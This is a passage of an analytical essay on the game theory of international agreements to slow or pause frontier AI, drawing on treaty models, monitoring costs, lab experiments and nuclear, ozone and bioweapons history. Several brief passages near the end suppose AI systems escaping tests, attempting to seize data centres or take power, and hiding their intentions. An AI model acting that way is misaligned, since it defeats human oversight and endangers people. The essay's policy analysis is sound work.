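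A country that is far ahead may not want to sign the treaty. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the treaty. It would sign if it thought the risk of catastrophe was 17% instead of 10%, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the treaty worth more to it.

Stronger enforcement isn't always better for trust. Chips that blocked forbidden training would stop most cheating, but if one state found a way around the block, its rival's chips would still be locked and the cheating state would gain a longer lead. Chips that only reported their use would let the rival respond at once, but would leave both sides with large amounts of computing power ready for a sudden race.

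The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating often exposes military secrets. The problem is worst for technologies that look alike in civilian and military use and are built into a country's whole economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that this rules out arms control for AI in general. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to single out, since it would need the very largest data centres and the economy wouldn't yet depend on it. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could change that. AI companies also already use the same chips for research and for serving customers, so inspectors would need to know what a data centre was doing as well as where it was.

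### Stopping alone and stopping together

Two papers from November 2026 use the same model of AI development to compare one-sided restraint with mutual restraint. The model's dangerous period runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe for a single developer. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. Slower development leaves more time for safety research, which makes each later stage less dangerous.

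*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If both race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and to 27% if both do. The leader can get nearly all of the benefit by itself because it can pause for that long and still be ahead. The follower makes about four fifths of its initial progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down as it catches up.

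A pause longer than 12 months has to be mutual, because otherwise the follower would overtake the leader. Two years of mutual restraint lowers the risk to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. If the follower's programme runs to completion anyway, the risk is 79%. A long pause is therefore worth far less without a plan for what the slower, less careful country does afterwards.

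Restraint by one lab achieves much less than restraint by all of them. The companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models three equal labs that each put half of their computing power into research that makes AI more capable. The common limit that is best for the labs as a group would cut this share to 0.06%, lengthen the dangerous period to 69 months and lower the risk from 75% to 6%. If one lab adopts that limit alone, its two rivals cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

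A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold either. Each lab bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds for the industry, and each month of delay lowers its chance of winning the market. The labs as a group should accept another month of delay if it lowers the accumulated danger by 0.25%, but a racing lab would require a reduction of 8.3%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

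Countries have the same temptation in Gan's model of an agreement. Each gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, 1.0 from a race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a government that detects cheating in time can restart its own programme, leaving both with 1.0. If the chance of timely detection is D, cheating against an honest partner yields an expected 3.2 − 2.2D. Honesty is at least as good once D reaches 32%, even though more than two thirds of attempts to cheat would still succeed at that level.

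At 32%, however, a government would have to be certain of its partner before it complied. The same payoffs give a belief threshold of

0.4(1 − D) / (1.8D − 0.3),

which falls to 33% when the chance of detection is 50%. Monitoring first turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and then lowers the confidence that the trust dilemma demands. But it costs money, and in Gan's example neither country would pay for a detection chance above 49% at the start of the pause. That leaves a threshold of about 36%.

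The agreement becomes less worthwhile the longer the pause lasts, because computing power keeps growing and a secret project started later would catch up sooner. Such a project would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months after two years, so inspectors would have less and less time to find it. With Gan's figures, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. Halving those costs extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling them means the agreement is not worthwhile even at the start. These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, but any agreement would have to deal with the shrinking catch-up time.

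If the risks are as high as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the threat to restart would not deter cheating. A government that caught its rival cheating would find it safer to stay paused than to restart and face an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the rival could predict this. In Gan's model, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and monitoring costs end the agreement about four months later. In Roussel and colleagues' Safe Harmony, by contrast, extreme danger makes both sides stop, because equal states that fear catastrophe that much have no wish to cheat. The results differ because control of the technology in Gan's model is valuable enough to tempt a state that expects its rival to stay paused.

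### If one player can end the game

Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma can often cooperate if they meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other later for cheating now. Opponents of an AI pause object that this reasoning fails when one party can end the game. Whoever builds superintelligence first might gain an irreversible lead, so the others would have no later chance to punish the cheating. A project to build it could also look like ordinary safety research until it had succeeded.

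The objection is partly right. As Abraham and colleagues explain, if both sides know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. But cooperation can survive if the end is uncertain and the players care enough about the future. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* notes that repetition can even make the dilemma's payoffs more like a stag hunt's.

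Abraham and colleagues also analyse a race that ends when the technology arrives, which may happen in any round. Suppose each country keeps to the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for good. Let e be the chance that the technology arrives in a given round. Leaving aside the profits that AI brings in the meantime, their condition for cooperation reduces to

K > e × (0.5 − x)(A − B).

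In a single round, the countries could cooperate only if the shared cost, K, exceeded the whole gain from accelerating. In the repeated race, K has to exceed only the part of that gain that a country can expect to collect by cheating before the other side responds. In the earlier example, the gain was 2.4 and K was 2, so the countries could not cooperate in a single round. In the repeated race they can, unless the technology is more than 83% likely to arrive before the response. If K were 0.5, the limit would be 21%.

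So the possibility of a final move doesn't by itself rule out cooperation, but it does if a cheat is likely to finish before anyone notices. Abraham and colleagues assume that e is the same at either pace, but the chance that matters is the one that applies while a country is secretly accelerating, which may be much higher. Interim profits make cheating more tempting if acceleration brings better commercial products straight away, but the prospect of many profitable years of cooperation is a reason to resist it.

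The objection also assumes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state that is confident its rival will cooperate doesn't want to cheat even in the last round, because it would risk a catastrophe to gain something it values less than mutual cooperation. Cooperation doesn't depend on future punishment in this case, so a fixed end date doesn't undermine it.

### When one choice is evidence of the other

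The belief threshold uses a single probability, q, which treats the rival's choice as independent of the agent's own. This suits causal decision theory when neither side can influence the other, but evidential decision theory requires two probabilities, one conditional on each choice the agent might make.

In the villages' prisoner's dilemma, evidential reasoning favours releasing the water if the neighbour is at least 50 percentage points more likely to release given that Weir does than given that it doesn't. In their trust dilemma, it favours releasing if the neighbour is at least 75% likely to release given that Weir does. Suppose that in the trust dilemma Weir is 60% sure its neighbour will release, but would be 80% sure if it decided to release its own water. An evidential council would use the 80% figure and open the sluices, while a causal one would use the 60% figure and keep them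 shut.

Near-identical copies of one computer program might make choices that are this closely linked. Washington and Beijing have different institutions, information and fears, so a private decision in one capital is probably weak evidence about the other's. But if Beijing can see that Washington has stopped and is more likely to stop as a result, Washington's public decision has influenced Beijing's, and that influence counts under both theories.

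## Evidence on how often coordination succeeds

A government can use a belief threshold to decide whether it is confident enough to cooperate, but it needs other evidence to estimate how often parties in that position manage to cooperate. That evidence comes from experiments in which students stand to lose small sums of money, and from a handful of treaties.

### Paying to prevent a loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing that money too, with a probability of 90% in ten of the groups, 50% in another ten and 10% in the last ten.

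Five of the ten groups reached the target when the probability of loss was 90%. One did at 50%, and none did at 10%.

Most of those failures came from groups that had no good reason to reach the target, so they were not failures to coordinate. A player who pays a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €4 when the probability of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50%, and €36 when it is 10%. At 10% the players were right not to fill the fund, and at 50% they had nothing to gain on average by filling it. At 90% they had a good reason to fill it, and half of the groups did.

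The players needed only a low chance of success to justify paying. Suppose a player must choose between paying €20 and paying nothing. If the other five pay their shares, paying leaves the player €20 and refusing leaves an expected €4. If the others pay nothing, paying leaves an expected €2 and refusing €4. Paying is then worthwhile if there is at least an 11% chance that all five others will pay. If the five decide independently, each must be about 64% likely to pay for the chance to be that high.

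Later groups succeeded more often. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) repeated the 90% version in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, and nine of fifteen groups succeeded. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk*, by Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025), fifteen of seventeen did. Their groups lost 90% of their remaining money for certain if they missed the target, and the fund bought real carbon permits. Either of these may have helped. Some groups also faced a 20% chance of losing everything whether or not they reached the target, to represent wars and pandemics, and they succeeded about as often as the others.

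So when cooperation is clearly worthwhile and everybody knows exactly how much is needed, between half and nine tenths of small groups manage it.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Groups facing a real danger rarely know exactly how much they must contribute to avoid it. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports an experiment on the effect of this uncertainty, with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell below a threshold, each member lost €15. Players announced non-binding pledges, then decided once how much to contribute.

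The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version. In one version the players knew it was exactly 150, while in the others they knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere in a range.

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that made themselves safe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
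| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the third row, no group escaped the loss, although the range was only ten chips wider.

The cost and benefit of one expensive chip to its buyer explain the drop. After its €0.05 return, the chip costs the buyer €0.95. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of ten chips, one more chip lowers the chance of loss by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. In a range of twenty, it lowers the chance by a twentieth, which is worth only €0.75, so the buyer loses money even though the chip is worth €7.50 to the group as a whole. The buyer breaks even at a range of 15.8 chips. Players face a trust dilemma when the range is narrower than that and a prisoner's dilemma when it is wider.

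Uncertainty about the size of the loss has no such effect. In a 2012 experiment with the same kind of game, Barrett and Dannenberg kept the threshold fixed but made the loss uncertain, and cooperation held up. A player who knows the threshold can still see that falling short would be costly, and needs only a rough idea of how costly.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information could help groups that started out not knowing the threshold avoid the loss. They again used six players with $40 each over ten rounds, but let the players announce pledges. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 avoided the loss 90% of the time. Groups that knew only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance on average. Halfway through, some of these groups received an unexpected warning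 that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made no difference, with a 38% chance of avoiding the loss. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61%.

With only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. The effect on contributions was clearer: the average group paid in $124 after the narrow warning and $101 without one. But only two of the ten groups that got the narrow warning paid the $132 ($22 per member) that would have made them completely safe.

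The groups behind the 42% figure paid in almost as much as a group acting as a single person would have, so the figure does not show another collapse of cooperation. With a range as wide as $0 to $240, safety is so expensive that such a group would have paid in about $107 and accepted a 56% chance of loss. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, by contrast, every group would have gained from buying complete safety. A bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of poor cooperation unless the group could have done better.

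### From students to governments

These tables are a poor basis for estimating a government's chance of success, but the experiments are better evidence about what helps or hurts coordination. The students faced equal partners, knew all the payoffs and could not cheat in secret. But they had less than an hour and could not punish anyone, whereas diplomats can spend years designing inspections and penalties.

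Unlike players in an ordinary six-player game, diplomats spend other people's money. In Milinski and colleagues' 2016 experiment, some groups consisted of six "countries" of three players, each with an elected representative who paid on behalf of all three. Only a third of these groups reached the target in their first game, compared with 60% of ordinary six-player groups. Voters then tended to re-elect representatives who had paid in less. But the more generous representatives learned to make up the shortfall, covering it in four of fifteen groups in the first game and in ten of fifteen by the third. Countries that have dealt with each other before may therefore reach a target even when some of them pay less than their share.

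It is less clear whether officials think like students. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the groups responded differently in only 12% of 162 comparisons. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the count but doubted that it was reassuring, because most of the experiments had hardly affected either group. In the 30 cases where the experiment did affect elites, they differed from the public 63% of the time, though picking out those cases exaggerates the difference somewhat. *Public and Expert Preferences in Survey Experiments in Foreign Policy* reports an experiment in which State Department employees were more opposed than the public to attacking other democracies, and had stronger preferences about war and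 peace in general.

### Four agreements

**The Baruch Plan.** In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements could provide security after that. Their view shaped the plan that Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international agency would control and inspect atomic energy, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator.

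On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *1946*, a newspaper dispatch from that day, Kihss (1946) called this "a historic agreement on major principles". The Soviet Union could block the plan with its veto in the Security Council, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives that veto as the reason the plan was never adopted. The Department of Energy's history calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

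Ten of the twelve votes were in favor, but that meant little without the Soviet Union, the one other country racing to build the bomb. Two weeks earlier, a UN committee had unanimously adopted a resolution on atomic weapons that used much of the Soviet foreign minister's wording. The two sides agreed that the danger was urgent, but they could not agree on who would give up what first.

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. In 1975 there were five declared nuclear powers, plus India, which had tested a device, and Israel, which had not acknowledged its weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

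Kennedy had added the words "unless we are successful", so he was describing the default path, which the world then avoided, though people often cite this as a forecast that proved too gloomy. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed. American security guarantees gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and Washington put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to stop trying to build one. The treaty also did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

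In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that most observers had thought such controls impossible, although negotiators have some reason to remember their task as harder than it was. Governments later tightened the limits several times, every country joined, and production of the chemicals has almost ended.

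Barrett and Dannenberg attribute much of this to trade, as do Hurlstone and colleagues. Members of the protocol restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members. The villages' first payoff table shows how such a penalty works. When its neighbour releases water, Weir gets 4 by releasing its own and 5 by keeping it. Suppose the neighbour will stop trading with any village that lets it release water alone, and that this lowers the offender's payoff by 2. Weir then gets only 3 by keeping its water, and should release it if it is at least 50% sure that its neighbour will do the same. The penalty turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma even though the villages are no more generous than before. It also helped the protocol that few companies made the chemicals and that the largest could sell substitutes.

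The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspections. Richard Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. Western governments accepted a ban they could not verify, partly because they thought the weapons had little military use. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

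The success rate in these four cases depends on how success is defined. Governments concluded an agreement in three, and the most important parties largely kept it in two. The catastrophe has not happened in any of the four, including the one where the talks failed. An estimate of p can use any of these definitions, but the residual risk, r1, has to use the same one. If a signed treaty counts as success, r1 has to include the danger that a signatory will build a hidden laboratory. If only a treaty that its members obey counts, r1 can be lower, but p must be lower too.

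### Which past to count

Those four cases are not a random sample. Writers return to them because they are dramatic or instructive, and three of them produced treaties, which most proposals never do. Suppose that out of 100 proposed agreements, 20 lead to serious negotiations, 10 produce a treaty and 7 of the treaties hold. Then 70% of treaties, 35% of serious negotiations and 7% of proposals succeed. A campaigner who has only a draft proposal needs the 7% figure, while a minister whose rival has already sent a delegation can use the 35% figure.

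The history of nuclear weapons can serve as a reference class for AI risk, meaning a set of past cases used as a guide to a new one. *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck, 2020), by an AI safety researcher, describes two camps that draw opposite conclusions from this history. Buck's camp points to near misses and reckless decisions, such as the Soviet system for automatic retaliation, and puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40% to 80%. The other camp points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and puts the risk at 1% to 10%.

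In the post, Buck concedes that the optimists would have won a bet in 1945 on how many weapons would be fired, since he might have put the chance of none at only 30%. But he says he would have won most bets on whether governments would do reckless things, to which he would have given a 30% chance and the optimists 5%. If the optimists had put the chance of no weapons being fired at 90%, the peaceful outcome favours them by three to one. Each reckless act favours Buck by six to one, so a single one would put him ahead. But the score depends on which bets are counted, and the optimists say that only the bet on weapons fired concerns the thing anyone cares about.

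A commenter, David Manheim, disputed even the second group of bets. He pointed out that governments agreed to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to limits on strategic arms, and that South Africa, Libya and several former Soviet republics gave up their weapons or programmes. Anyone who had bet against such steps every year would have lost in some years. Another commenter thought that people form groups easily but that the groups decay. The expiry of New START fits that pattern.

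Rohin Shah, who mostly shares the optimists' view, argued that something unknown must be preventing the worst failures. People may try harder when the stakes are higher, but Buck could see no sign that they had done so over nuclear weapons compared with smaller problems. Shah limited the claim to accidents, which almost everyone wants to prevent, and noted that the Second World War killed about 2% of humanity. A race between rival states involves both a risk of accident and a conflict, so a good record on accidents supports only part of the case for an agreement.

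Survival is also hard to learn from because, if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it as a failure. Lukas Finnveden worked through an example in which humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling nuclear weapons.

| | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity is competent | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Humanity is incompetent | 10% | 20% | 70% |

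Everyone has survived, which had a 70% chance of happening if humanity is competent and a 10% chance if it is not. The ordinary calculation therefore raises the probability of competence from 50% to 87.5%. An alternative rule first assumes that the reasoner is alive. Under either hypothesis, almost all survivors live in worlds that avoided catastrophe, so being in one is little evidence of competence, and the probability rises only from 50% to 52%. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right.

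Shah answered that most nuclear wars would have left plenty of people to remember them. If the bad outcomes in the example killed only a tenth of humanity, the alternative rule would give 87%, almost the same as the ordinary rule. The problem is therefore serious for dangers that kill everyone or no one, as some people expect of superintelligence, but small for most of the history the two camps were arguing about.

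The choice of reference class for a halt to AI development depends on which features matter. A halt looks most like the Baruch Plan in who has to agree, since both involve two suspicious rivals with one of them ahead. If small data centres or better algorithms made cheating easy to hide, a halt would resemble the biological weapons treaty. If training a dangerous system takes a huge and visible building, the nuclear treaty is a closer match, because inspectors can find a plant that enriches uranium.

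Someone who counts only the Baruch Plan and the biological weapons treaty has two failures and no successes. That is a reason for pessimism, but two cases are too few to support a precise estimate. Two failures in a row would happen 64% of the time if the true chance of success were 20%, and 90% of the time if it were 5%. This history therefore does little to narrow the 5% to 20% chance of success that Plan A gives for its own proposal.

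### AI at the end of 2026

Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes cooperation on AI as "near impossible" at present. The United States has the leading companies and can regulate them itself, so it has little reason to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. International bodies have neither the power nor the expertise to enforce a deal. The institute expects serious rules only after a crisis makes inaction worse than agreement.

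The Chinese objection applies more to some proposals than to others. Counting chips and checking whether a data centre is idle would reveal less than opening the models. Plan A's requirement that developers publish their training research would reveal much more.

Several events in 2026 suggest more demand for restraint than the institute's analysis implies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help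 build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The United States could impose a 90-day wait without China, since that is much shorter than the year for which Gan's leading country could pause alone. Amodei's proposal is therefore better evidence that domestic limits are possible than that a treaty is possible. A domestic limit could still help a later treaty by showing that Washington was willing to accept some of the burden.

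The September White House accord is less demanding. It sets no limit on speed and, as Gan points out, contains no penalties. Audits might lead the companies to spend more on safety, but that can achieve only so much during a race. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety research from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%.

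An essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that advanced models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If Chinese leaders share these fears, Roussel and colleagues' model implies that Beijing would need less assurance about Washington before agreeing to pause.

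Like the unanimous resolution of December 1946, though, an essay commits nobody to anything. By early December 2026, neither government had offered to limit how fast its companies develop AI if the other did the same. Such an offer would be stronger evidence about p than any number of warnings.

The estimate also depends on whether a crisis could make agreement more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a frightening but survivable AI disaster, and that agreement has a 40% chance after such a disaster and a 3% chance without one. The overall chance of agreement is then 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.03, or about 14%, compared with 3% if the estimate considers only present politics. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* similarly concludes from the Baruch Plan that a spectacular new technology and a sense of crisis can turn a proposal that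 seemed naive into official policy.

A crisis may still leave governments unsure how close they are to losing control. If an AI system escaped from a test, for example, they would learn that something was wrong, but not how much more capable the next system could safely be. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, students ignored a vague warning and responded to a precise one.

### When the estimate affects the outcome

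A forecast that two governments won't cooperate can make them less likely to, because each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Suppose each of two equal states will pause if it sees at least a 31% chance that the other will. A respected panel announces that the chance is 10%. If both governments believe the panel, both race, and the panel appears to have been right. If it had announced 50% and both had believed it, both would have paused. The panel could not have discovered the correct number in advance, because the number depended on what it announced.

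The effect is usually weaker, since governments listen to many people and have reasons of their own. Suppose the chance of an agreement is 2% plus half of whatever chance officials believe it has. If they believe the chance is 4%, it is 4%, and no other estimate stays accurate once officials accept it. Persuading them that agreement is impossible would halve the chance to 2%. If an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, halving its chance in this way would add 1.2 points to the risk.

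Officials can also make this mistake about themselves. An American adviser who says a treaty is impossible because Washington would never sign is predicting a decision that the adviser helps make. A government estimating its own p should set aside its reluctance and consider only what the others would do.

This doesn't justify announcing a higher chance than the evidence supports. In the example, convincing officials that the chance is 20% would raise it to only 12%. They would then see agreements fail more often than forecast and would trust the next forecast less. A government that believed the 20% figure might also stop without waiting for its rival and lose out as a result.

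Expectations matter only when the parties would cooperate if they trusted each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would defect even then. More optimism in 1946 would not have settled the disputes over whether the Soviet Union could veto penalties against itself, or whether the United States should give up its bombs before inspections began.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment with students shows the same limit. When the threshold was known or nearly known, players mostly used their pledges to tell the others what they intended to give, and then gave it. When the threshold was very uncertain, they said afterwards that they had pledged mainly to encourage the others to contribute. With the widest range of possible thresholds, only 18% of players gave as much as they had pledged.

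## How errors in the probabilities change the verdict

Every probability in the basic comparison is an estimate, and some are little better than guesses. An error of a given size may reverse the decision or leave it unchanged, depending on which probability is wrong.

The advantage of an attempt is V[p(r0 − r1) − (1 − p)(rF − r0)] − c. If the other quantities are fixed, each percentage point added to p increases the advantage by the same amount, 0.01 × V(rF − r1), whether p started at 1% or at 50%. Expected utility is therefore linear in p, so when p is uncertain, only its average matters. Suppose half of Weir's council puts the clerk's chance at 5% and the other half at 15%. Sending the clerk has an advantage of −0.25 if the first group is right and 1.25 if the second is. The average is 0.5, which is what the council got by using 10%. If the council must decide today and can't find out more,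 it should make the same choice whether its 10% estimate is vague or well researched.

Break-even chances don't average in this way, so an agent should average the risks before dividing. Suppose an agreement is equally likely to cut the risk by 70 or 20 percentage points, the cost is 1% of V, and failure is harmless. Then p* is 1.4% in the first case and 5% in the second, for an average of 3.2%. But the average cut is 45 points, so an agent who can't tell the cases apart needs only a 2.2% chance of success.

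### When two estimates move together

That calculation also assumes that the chance of success, p, is the same in both cases. If it isn't, multiplying the averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose p is equally likely to be 18% or 2%, averaging 10%, and the cut is again 70 or 20 points, averaging 45. Multiplying these averages gives an expected reduction of 4.5 points, but the true figure depends on which value of p goes with which cut.

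| | Reduction when p is 18% | Reduction when p is 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement is likelier where it helps more | 0.18 × 70 = 12.6 points | 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Agreement is likelier where it helps less | 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 points | 0.02 × 70 = 1.4 points | 2.5 points |

If an attempt's downsides are as bad as four points of risk, the averages make it look barely worthwhile, but it is clearly worthwhile in the first row and a mistake in the second. The difference between each row's result and 4.5 is the covariance of p and the cut, which measures how much they rise and fall together.

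The main reason to expect the first row is that warning events, such as a failed attempt by an AI system to seize a data centre, are more likely if AI really is dangerous, and they make governments more willing to sign. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes a forecast by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who expects that AIs trying to take power would have near misses before they were strong enough to succeed. The blogger gives a 60% chance that governments would then shut them down and ban them worldwide.

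The second row is also possible. The most dangerous systems might be the best at hiding their intentions, so there would be no warning in the cases where an agreement would help most. Governments may also sign most readily when a treaty requires little of them. An agent who expects warnings should therefore estimate the chance of success and the reduction in risk separately for futures with and without a warning, then combine them.

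### The plan at the top of the list

If a foundation compares ten campaigns and funds the one with the highest estimated value, that estimate will probably be too high, even if the staff have no bias towards optimism. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* that choosing the highest estimate selects for overestimated value as well as for real value.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen plan's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the truly best plan's estimate, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best plan's estimate, which averages zero.

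The effect can be large. In an example from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim reproduces, three plans are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve. The highest estimate then exceeds the truth by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With ten plans, the average excess is 1.54. Real differences between the plans reduce this excess, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values of three plans are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54, not the 0.22 they originally gave, according to their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

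Shared errors also reduce the tendency to overestimate the plan that looks best. If the value of every campaign rests on the same estimate of the default risk, overestimating that risk inflates all of them and gives none an advantage. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, two equally good plans each have an even chance of looking better or worse than they are. The plan that looks best is overestimated 75% of the time if the errors are independent and 50% of the time if they are identical.

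The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected before studying the plan:

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior,

where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

Suppose Weir's council hears ten plans for winning over the neighbours, and the most promising has an estimated 20% chance of success. Past attempts of this sort suggest that such plans succeed 8% of the time on average, with a spread of 4 percentage points between good plans and bad ones. The council's estimates are typically off by 8 points. The spread of errors is twice the spread of true values, so α is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the corrected chance is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 8% = 10.4%. That is still enough for the even-tempered clerk, who needs 6.7%. It is too little for the clerk whose failure would raise the danger by a point and who needs 12.5%, though the original 20% would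 have sent that clerk too. (The formula assumes bell curves, which fit small probabilities only roughly.)

Correcting estimates matters most when some options are much harder to assess than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated 30 charitable projects whose true effects had a spread of 100 lives. Half were well studied, with errors of about 50 lives, and half were speculative, with errors of about 200. A donor who took the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93% of the time, and that was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives. The formula multiplies the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. A donor who used it chose a well-studied project 90% of the time and chose the right kind of project 75% of the time.

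A treaty campaign doesn't necessarily deserve a discount of four fifths just because it is speculative. titotal gave speculative and well-studied projects the same spread of true effects. If the true effects of campaigns vary four times as much as those of well-studied projects, both kinds get the same correction. Nobody observes the true effects, so both spreads are guesses. Some evaluators have also already applied part of the discount. GiveWell, which ranks charities, multiplies its estimate for deworming by 0.13 because the estimate depends heavily on one experiment, and titotal warns against adding a second correction.

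### Too many steps and too few

People often estimate p by multiplying the probabilities of the steps toward an agreement. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023) used this method to forecast whether AI would be able to do nearly any human task, for no more than $25 an hour, by 2043. It listed the software and hardware advances this would need, and the political and economic disruptions it would have to avoid. It gave each step a probability between 16% and 95%, conditional on the earlier steps, and the product was 0.4%.

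In the forum discussion, one critic called the case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", since a better result in one area could make up for a worse one in another. For example, very efficient algorithms would make cheap hardware less necessary. The sum of five random numbers has an even chance of being above its average, but someone who requires each number to be above its own average will put the chance at 1 in 32. The authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, so they had allowed for progress in one area to speed up another. That is a good answer to the charge that they treated the steps as independent, but a less convincing defence of requiring every step.

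Another commenter found a problem with the conditioning. The authors gave about 1% to the technical steps and then a 62% chance that something would derail progress. But if the technical steps are so unlikely by 2043, then in most futures where they do happen, they happen just before 2043, leaving little time for anything to go wrong. Lowering the 62% to 10% would more than double the final probability, to about 0.9%.

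Later forecasts are far higher. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. These imply a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, which is fifty times the 2023 figure for a date four years earlier. The institute's definition was easier to meet, since it counted only non-physical work and allowed AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour. That explains some of the gap, but probably not all.

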